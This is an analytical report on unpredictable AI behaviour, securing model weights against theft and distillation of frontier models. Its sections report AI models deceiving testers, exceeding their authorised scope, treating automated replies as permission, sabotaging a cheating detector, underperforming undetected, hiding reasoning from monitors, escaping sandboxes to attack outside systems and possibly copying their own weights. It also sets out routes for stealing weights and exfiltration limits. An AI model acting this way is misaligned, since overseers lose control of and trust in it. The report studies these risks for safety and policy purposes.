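Training on one narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. They then asked the model ordinary questions on other topics, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

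The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave users dangerous advice. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

The control experiments strengthen this result. Models did not become misaligned when trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. Since the insecure code was the same, the apparent deception of the user seems to have mattered more than the flaws. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. The resulting model often misbehaved with the phrase and almost never without it, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would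 have passed the model.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) later reported the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial tips or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and even a model with 500 million parameters showed some effect.

These researchers deliberately chose bad training data, which a careful developer wouldn't do. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) is closer to normal practice. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that Anthropic knew were vulnerable to those tricks. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to do worse on tests of unrelated misconduct, even though nobody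 had rewarded it for such misconduct. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

In the same experiment, the researchers found a simple remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) also found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples could largely restore its good behavior.

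The effect may also be partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe it as broad but uneven across questions. They found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. When they changed the learning schedule, they found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

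These experiments all produced modified copies rather than new models, but they show that a developer can't assume training affects only the behavior it targets. A new frontier model goes through far more training on a much wider range of tasks, so it has more chances to pick up habits its developer didn't intend. Developers also include a lot of training meant to prevent this, but these experiments don't show how often that training fails.

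### Successive models in the same test

Better evidence comes from giving successive frontier models the same test. In September 2026, AISI published a comparison of three OpenAI models in a simulated security exercise. AISI counted how often each model went beyond its assignment and carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people's programs rely on). A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

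Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then tightened the instructions to restrict the exercise to a list of local systems. Help Net Security reports that Astra still sometimes completed an attack on targets on the simulated internet.

Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An evaluator who counted only requests for permission would have ranked Astra the most careful of the three models.

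The jump from 6.3% to 29.2% probably overstates how much more willing Astra is to attack than Sol. AISI counted completed attacks, and Astra is much better at hacking, so some of the difference may come from attempts that Sol would have failed to complete. This hardly matters to the victim, but it matters to forecasters because greater skill is easier to predict than a change in willingness.

The rates also don't apply to the public product, because AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. AISI warns that Astra may have detected signs that the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result. It could have attacked more often if it responded as if nothing were real, or less often if it responded as if it were being tested.

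OpenAI's own tests were much more favourable. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, described the model as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. It was also harder to trick with malicious instructions hidden in web pages, and less likely to delete data or make unauthorised purchases.

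Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for omitting independent findings that undercut this picture, though the accompanying system card described them. The criticism is fair, but the two sets of results are compatible. AISI's exercise gave the model a reason to attack someone, which most coding tasks don't, so a model could easily improve on those tasks and get worse in the exercise.

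The halved flag count also needs some caution because OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor. Astra can control its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) better than Sol can, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. Even so, the flag count may have fallen partly because misconduct became harder to detect.

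AISI designed its exercise around earlier incidents and considers this a valuable way to find related failures. But it says a full assessment "also requires spotting novel failures that have not occurred in prior models," which it calls an urgent and open technical question. A test of known misconduct can show whether a new model does more or less of it, but not what else the model does.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

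On 28 September, the same day AISI published its results, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back.

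OpenAI had been trying to reduce "model laziness", in which a model gives up when a task becomes difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which a more persistent model is more useful but may also be more inclined to work around obstacles that people put there on purpose. OpenAI had also trained persistence into the research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

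According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to keep Astra's base model for later GPT-6 models, investigate what caused the deception, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behavior. The company therefore seems to think post-training caused the problem, or can at least correct it. If post-training did cause it, a developer can get an unexpectedly worse model without a new pretraining run.

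The episode is also evidence that testing is useful. OpenAI found the problem before customers had the model, and cancelled a planned launch because of it.

OpenAI's next attempt had mixed results. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the model about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) also got worse during development, and OpenAI had to adjust which requests the model refuses. Mowshowitz thinks level scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. His worry is reasonable, though it would be hard for any test result to satisfy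 him.

### Harm before release

Testing a finished model before release doesn't cover what it does during training. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline during a training run used a public chatbot. The model, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra, got around the company's internet restrictions by exploiting a weakness involving DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

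The agent found a way out of an environment that OpenAI had already tightened after the attack on Hugging Face. Its offence, using a chatbot without permission, was fairly minor, and OpenAI said it had contained the incident. A model's weights also keep changing during reinforcement learning, so a clean test one day is only partial evidence about the version running the next day.

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI fixed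 the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It found no trivial way for agents to escape while hiding from its monitors.

Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

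Other unreleased models had already affected people outside OpenAI, including the one behind the Hugging Face attack. Axios reports that, in a separate test, another internal model from the same family as Astra found signing keys left by earlier agents and used them to create an administrator credential. An experimental model also accessed an Australian health database. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

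Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Such an order would address this kind of danger better than a rule about release would. But oversight of training alone would not have prevented every incident, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated at the time.

### How far a new model resembles the last one

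A new model's general ability is fairly easy to forecast. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one scale, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending the 14-point trend from GPT-5 would have given a prediction of about 165 for Astra.

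However, an index that averages many abilities has the same weakness as prediction error. One such index kept rising smoothly in the year that AISI's forecast for its hardest cyber test failed.

Behavior has been less regular. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks. With the later results, that makes four comparisons between OpenAI models within one year.

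| Newer model | Compared with | OpenAI's own tests of conduct | AISI's supply-chain test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Worse at keeping to the user's intent | Up from 0% to 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Better, with about half the serious flags | Up from 6.3% to 29.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Worse on honesty and staying in scope | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Similar on most tests, worse at reporting obstacles | – |

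The general kind of failure was predictable. All the problems in the table involve going too far to finish a task or giving an incomplete account of the work, and a tester who had studied GPT-5.6 would have known to look for both. But in OpenAI's tests, even the direction of the change varied from one model to the next. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks, so it apparently did not foresee the result for that model.

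A developer that has run one model a million times without a failure has a great deal of evidence about how copies of that model will behave, at least on similar tasks. But all those runs amount to a sample of one model for predicting how its next model will behave. Four comparisons from a single company are better than one, but far too few to estimate how often a new model turns out dangerously worse.

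Copies of an existing model are therefore much more predictable than a new model in conduct, moderately more predictable in particular abilities, and only slightly more predictable in general ability. The difference is largest before and during training. Once a developer has thoroughly tested the finished model, its copies are about as predictable as copies of the old one, except that nobody has yet seen how the new model behaves over months of ordinary use. Copies of an existing model can still behave unexpectedly in a new situation, as happened when hundreds of agents found a shared message board. A new training run adds uncertainty about the model itself, which the developer can reduce only by running a model that might already be dangerous.

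## Whether model weights can be kept from theft

Export licences, verified access and decisions not to publish all limit who can hold a model's weights, but they depend on the developer's security because a thief can ignore them. In 2024, RAND set out a now widely used way to measure that security, after interviewing 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies.

### Attackers and security levels

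RAND lists 38 routes to a model's weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's computers
- using stolen or guessed passwords and other credentials
- defeating the system that controls access
- going around that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy
- exploiting weaknesses specific to AI software and models
- reaching isolated networks or intercepting signals
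- entering buildings or handling equipment without permission
- tampering with suppliers' products or services
- recruiting, bribing or threatening people

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, then asked experts how likely each class was to succeed with each route against an average technology company with basic security. The experts put the chance of success through bribery at no more than 20% for an amateur, 60–80% for the most capable criminal or similar group, and over 80% for a top state operation. Eight of the 38 routes were probably feasible only for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals could miss them.

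The estimates are for one operation against one target. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who makes five attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8⁵).

RAND defines its five security levels by the class of attacker that each should withstand.

| Level | Whom it should stop | What it roughly requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Encrypted weights, access logs, two-step login, up-to-date software |
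| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, testing by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | A few central copies, restricted software for using them, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run over 100 a year | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, encryption during use, four layers |
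| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network or specialised sealed hardware, constant supervision, eight layers |

According to RAND, a system at any of the first four security levels can "likely" stop its attackers. RAND is more cautious about the top level, SL5, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers. It considered SL5 impossible to achieve as of 2024.

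The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system would do much to stop a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses. A developer can also meet most of a level's requirements and still get little protection, because a thief needs only one forgotten copy on a badly secured server.

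### What each defence stops

The simplest defence is to let fewer people and machines reach the weights. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of stealing the weights or of letting a thief in. With 1,000 such people, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 63%. With 50 people it is about 5%. At SL3, RAND would let 50 people work directly with the weights on an isolated network and 20 make copies. Some of its experts wanted to restrict access to a few dozen people at most, but others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Most employees don't need direct access, since they can use and even fine-tune a model through software that never shows them the weights.

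Two-person approval stops a lone disloyal employee, or a hacker who has taken over one employee's account. From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends that two people approve every change to sensitive code, and that a senior executive be among those who approve a full copy of the weights. Two employees can still conspire, and a hacker may control two accounts, so SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours to prevent an attacker from proposing and approving a change while the staff are asleep.

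Isolating a cluster from the internet shuts out most remote hackers. But new data and software still have to come in, and RAND counts digital access to isolated networks among its 38 routes for stealing weights. A developer can't fully isolate a public chatbot, because customers have to reach it.

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. A technique called confidential computing narrows this gap. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, which runs approved code and outputs nothing but the model's answers. An intruder who controls the rest of the server would find only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this as the next step. It also came fourth for importance in a ranking by more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists, which Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in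 *AI Security Priorities*, describe. (Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells AI security services, and they disclose that several of its recommendations could bring the company business.)

Current chips don't yet protect model weights well enough. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, and that manufacturers don't claim their chips resist physical attacks. A thief might also leak the weights by combining approved operations that are each harmless alone.

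A stricter design would put the weights in a sealed device that can run the model but can't release them. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites use such hardware to protect their most valuable encryption keys. RAND considers the approach far more robust than its other proposals, because even a group of authorised employees couldn't extract the weights. But it knew of no version for AI in 2024, and Gekker and colleagues still list it as something to design and build. Unlike an encryption key, which is tiny and does one simple job, a frontier model fills the memory of many chips that have to exchange data constantly.

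Supplier checks are meant to catch compromises in products the developer buys. At SL3, RAND wants any supplier that could access sensitive material to be as secure as the developer. By SL5, the developer would write its own software or get it from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security agencies. This would take a lot of work because popular machine-learning software depends on many other packages, and RAND doubts that the main platforms would pass a strict review.

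### Limiting outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data can still work after the other defences have failed. It takes advantage of the size of the weights. Suppose a cluster can send out no more than 1 megabyte per second in total. A 1-terabyte file would then take

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Without the limit, the same file took 800 seconds over the 10 Gbit/s link in the worked example. Over eleven days, security staff have a good chance to notice a connection running at full capacity and cut it off.

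The figure is less reassuring if the thief doesn't need the whole file. RAND warns that models work fairly well with only 4 bits per weight, and that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities in models that use only part of their network for each token. It advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size.

| What the thief takes | Amount of data | Time at 1 megabyte per second |
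|---|---|---|
| All the weights at 8 bits each | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days |
| All the weights at 4 bits each | 500 gigabytes | 5.8 days |
| A quarter of the weights at 4 bits each | 125 gigabytes | 1.4 days |
| RAND's assumed useful part | 100 gigabytes | 1.2 days |

A patient thief could use a tenth of the allowed rate and take 116 days to copy the full file, which would be much harder to spot. State hackers can wait that long, and RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. The limit also has to cover all connections together, since ten connections at 1 megabyte per second each would cut the time from 11.6 days to 28 hours. It doesn't prevent someone from carrying the file out on a hard drive.

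RAND's own limits are far stricter. At SL4, hardware would restrict total output per year to about 5% of the size of the weights. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second, roughly 630 times less than in the example. Copying the full file would take 20 years, and copying a quarter of the weights at 4 bits per weight would take two and a half years. RAND's additional limit for an isolated SL5 network, 50 gigabytes a month, is looser for a model this small, so the SL4 limit would have to stay in force too.

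Such limits conflict with selling access to a model. The developer in the worked example could generate about 7.7 million tokens a second, which is about 31 megabytes of legitimate output at roughly 4 bytes of text per token. A limit of 1 megabyte a second would allow the output of only about 2,500 of its 77,000 copies. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits are worth having.

The developer can tightly limit the data that leaves its training and research clusters, and let the clusters that serve customers send out only the model's answers. A thief who controls a server in one of the customer clusters might still hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking the answers against what the model should have produced. The checks would need to allow for small rounding differences, which make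 answers vary even when no one has tampered with them.

### The SL5 Standard and a national sprint

The most detailed plan for reaching the top level comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project based at the Institute for Security and Technology. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is dated March 2026 and appeared online in May. Its acknowledgments list OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief among the contributors, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

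The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend several years and up to $1 billion on the operation. The draft is mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, whose models would be worth more for building their successors than for selling to customers.

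Such a company would do its training and internal work on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, smaller "weight enclaves" would hold the most sensitive models. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run in an enclave, and its boundary would have a physical limit on outgoing data. Any larger transfer would require encrypted storage devices.

The buildings would follow an American government standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding against radio signals, double-doored entrances and almost no windows. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times, and two people would have to approve operations on the weights. The company would vet staff at five levels of access, and would vet those who handle weights most closely.

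The first draft concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features. It acknowledges uncertainty about whether a private company can vet employees well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material in training data, and whether long-distance links between sites can be made secure. If the links can't be secured, training one model across several sites might become impractical.

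The network also doesn't solve the problem of protecting a model that the public uses. It supports development, training and internal use, so it best suits a model that a company keeps to itself. Once the company offers the model over the internet, some copies of the weights have to sit on machines that customers can reach, at least indirectly. RAND proposes protecting those copies with the sealed device, which doesn't exist yet.

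Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US government lead a two- to three-year programme covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared services such as threat intelligence. American spies and military hackers would attack important AI systems every quarter to test their defences. The government would build small secure data centres that can run models but not pretrain them, and then full-scale ones at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

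Nevo argues that companies won't pay for this themselves, because most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people and a company that spends heavily on security could fall behind rivals that don't. The argument is convincing for SL4 and SL5 but weaker for SL3, which a company would want anyway to protect a very expensive asset from criminals and competitors.

Both plans would give companies the option of SL5 without requiring them to use it straight away. The task force wants a company to be able to switch it on within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Waiting avoids slowing research before the danger justifies it. But somebody has to recognise the danger early enough, and the company cannot take back weights that a state steals during those months.

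### How well OpenAI and Anthropic guard their weights

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. If the rating is right, the companies can probably keep out most criminals, but not a capable state.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Free Press Journal (2026) reports that Anthropic had said in its August 2026 risk report that its defences were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Since RAND's SL3 includes protection against insiders, this fits a rating just below that level. Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the necessary security.

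Neither company disputed the rating in the replies Newsit relays. Anthropic agreed it needed to invest more in defending against states, and OpenAI said it had many layers of protection and used AI in some of them.

Anthropic introduced a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including two-person approval for access to weights and a limit on outgoing data. It aimed them mainly at attackers without state backing, and had never claimed to be safe from states. The company had also begun searching its offices for hidden surveillance devices, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

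The steps Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 go further. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that the company has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It is replacing outside software with its own and moving more than 100 additional employees to security and other safety work. Anthropic also delayed its next pretraining run, partly to improve the protection of its weights. It called the delay a precaution and said no security incident had prompted it.

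Restricted clusters and software built in-house are the kind of measures RAND asks for at SL4 and SL5, so Anthropic seems to be working on the right problems. But "highly restricted" could mean anything from a separate login to a building with no internet connection. Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, but that number doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain.

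Less is public about OpenAI. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had installed fingerprint scanners, limited sensitive projects to fewer employees and blocked unapproved outside connections, according to Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. A year later OpenAI's agents still got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The weights may have been better protected than the test environment, but the incident shows that a company can wrongly believe a system is isolated.

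None of the few known losses (the Meta and Mistral leaks and the unfinished models at Fireworks AI) was a confirmed break-in that took a finished frontier model. This record is only limited reassurance, because victims don't usually find out. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. A state that had copied a model's weights would have good reason to hide the theft and run the model in secret.

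Many of these defences rely on encryption. On 2 December the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies were a "significant threat" to it, though American officials said that the risk was not immediate or widespread. Someone who had recorded an encrypted transfer of weights might be able to decrypt it years later. The model would probably be out of date for a commercial rival by then, but it would still have any dangerous abilities.

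### The model as a thief

A developer may also have to guard the weights against the model itself. A misaligned model might try to copy itself to computers that its developer doesn't control, where nobody could switch it off or retrain it. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a form of insider threat. Their first draft has no measures specific to it, but they expect defences against states to address much of this threat too.

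AISI has tested parts of self-replication in controlled conditions, and models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautioned that the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where a developer would be watching and could respond. But these results date from 2025, and late-2026 models are far better at breaking into networks.

A model has advantages over an outside hacker because it already runs on machines that hold its weights, and employees increasingly ask it to write the code for those machines. One of OpenAI's internal models has used signing keys left by earlier agents to create an administrator credential. As far as anyone has reported, the agents involved were not trying to copy their own weights.

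Copying the weights would still be difficult. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared tips through a store of software packages, but a channel that carries short messages unnoticed may be much too slow or conspicuous to move a terabyte. A limit on outgoing data works equally well whether a person or a model is sending the file. The escaped model would also need hardware with enough fast memory to hold all its weights. It would have to rent or hijack that hardware and avoid discovery for as long as it ran, unless an outside accomplice provided a data centre.

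Developers can make the problem worse by relying on a model to build its own defences. Mathur reports that Claude is helping Anthropic write the software that will replace outside packages. The new code may well be safer than what it replaces, and people can't easily rewrite so much software without help. But a misaligned model could leave a weakness to exploit later. Anthropic would need people or unrelated models to check the code, since another copy of Claude might miss the same flaw or deliberately leave it in.

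Gekker and colleagues found that experts ranked the study of AI models' attacks on the systems that host them fifth for cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities. The ranking makes sense because a developer can have an agent try to escape from a sealed test environment at little cost, as OpenAI did this autumn.

### Whether security can hold against a state

Some of RAND's experts believed that a determined state would get through any defence. RAND cites successful attacks on US intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme, all of which had invested heavily in security. Its analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker working in secret, but a government could also send the police or the army to seize the weights of a company on its own soil.

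Imperfect security can still change what a state does. RAND notes that even the most advanced states carry out their top-priority operations infrequently. A company at SL3 might lose its weights to a routine operation, while a company at SL4 would force the attacker to use one of its scarcer and more expensive teams. But the weights of the world's best model are an obvious target for such a team.

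Independent layers of defence are the best protection against an attacker whose tools are unknown. If a state has a 50% chance of getting through any one layer, it gets through two layers 25% of the time, four layers 6%, and all eight of RAND's SL5 layers 0.4%. In practice, layers are rarely fully independent. The same administrator may look after three of them, or the same supplier may have provided the chips for five. RAND therefore wants testers to attack each layer as if all the others had already failed.

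Delaying a theft also helps. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If that is right, a thief in China who needed a year to steal a model would get one that Chinese companies could nearly match by then. The delay would protect an American company's commercial lead quite well. It would protect less against misuse, because a model that could help design a biological weapon would be just as dangerous a year later, unless governments had used the year to prepare.

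The risk of theft also rises with the number of companies that have similar models. Suppose five developers have models of similar ability, and each has a 90% chance of keeping its weights safe for a year. The chance that all five succeed is 59%. A state can steal from a less protected company if that company's model is nearly as good as the best-protected one, so one developer's move to SL5 would achieve little while the others stayed at SL3. This is a strong argument for making security compulsory. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more."

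The main drawback of stronger security is slower research. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that isolation, tighter control of suppliers and limits on employees' access could delay model development. According to UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, Rosen says a slower pace would make a company less competitive and have a real economic cost. Researchers who now try an idea in minutes might have to wait a day for approval. In a draft SL5 enclave, they couldn't write and run code interactively.

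Nobody has published a good estimate of the total delay. Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. If full SL5 slowed research by even 10%, a company would lose more than five weeks a year.

The slowdown would also affect safety research. RAND points out that popular tools for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, need full access to the weights and so don't meet its SL3 rules. Researchers would have to rebuild those tools or work in an isolated room. Much better protection against theft might therefore leave a developer knowing less about whether its model is safe to run.

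## How capabilities spread without theft of the weights

A rival that can't steal a model's weights can still buy access to the model and train on its answers, find out how the developer built it, or reach the same abilities through its own research. The faster these routes are, the less a developer gains from expensive protection for the weights.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains a "student" model to replicate the behaviour of a "teacher" model, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A company that uses a competitor's model as the teacher might follow five steps.

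1. It chooses the abilities it wants, such as writing software, and prepares thousands of prompts that call for them.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws away bad answers, such as code that fails its tests.
4. It trains its own pretrained model to predict the remaining answers, token by token.
5. It may then use reinforcement learning, with the teacher writing the tasks or grading the student's attempts.

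The fourth step uses the same kind of prediction error as pretraining, with the teacher's answers in place of human text. If T is the teacher's probability for a possible next token and S is the student's, the error at each position is

error = −Σ T(token) × ln S(token)

where the sum runs over every possible token. For a given teacher, this is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. A developer distilling its own model can use all the values of T. A customer usually sees only the token the teacher picked, and so trains the student to reduce −ln S(picked token). Over enough answers the average comes to the same thing, so the customer needs more data but can use the same method.

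Training a student model on another model's answers takes little money or compute. If a company collects 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the 16 billion tokens cost $400,000. If the student is the hypothetical 1-trillion-parameter model, training it once on all of them takes 6 × 50 billion × 16 billion = 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used for its original training. About 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could finish in under four hours. Reinforcement learning would take more compute, because the student has to generate many attempts at each task.

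In distillation, the student model learns the skills that the prompts bring out in the teacher model, and often the teacher's style. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights, and it mostly doesn't learn skills that the prompts didn't cover. The student also has to be capable enough to learn from the teacher's outputs. A weak model trained on a strong model's proofs may learn to write convincing proofs that contain mistakes. Distillation is therefore most useful to a company that has already paid for a good pretrained model.

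### The accusations against Chinese developers

The most detailed account from a company is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026. Anthropic said three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions |
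| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic traced the traffic through internet addresses and request metadata, and it traced DeepSeek's to specific researchers. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training on Claude's outputs. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

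The White House made a similar accusation in April, when its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, wrote to federal agencies about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by China-backed actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reported that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence after US officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 this way, and that some credited the company's technical innovations.

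On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

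The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the firms' development and cite its scale and sophistication as evidence. The scale alone doesn't show this, because billions of tokens are a tiny share of the trillions used in pretraining. They could still matter a great deal in post-training, where a few good examples of a hard task can help more than a large amount of ordinary text. To find out how much they matter, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers.

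Some of the details are also doubtful. The NSA, CISA and FBI list the American models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later version, but in that case the stated period is wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download for free.

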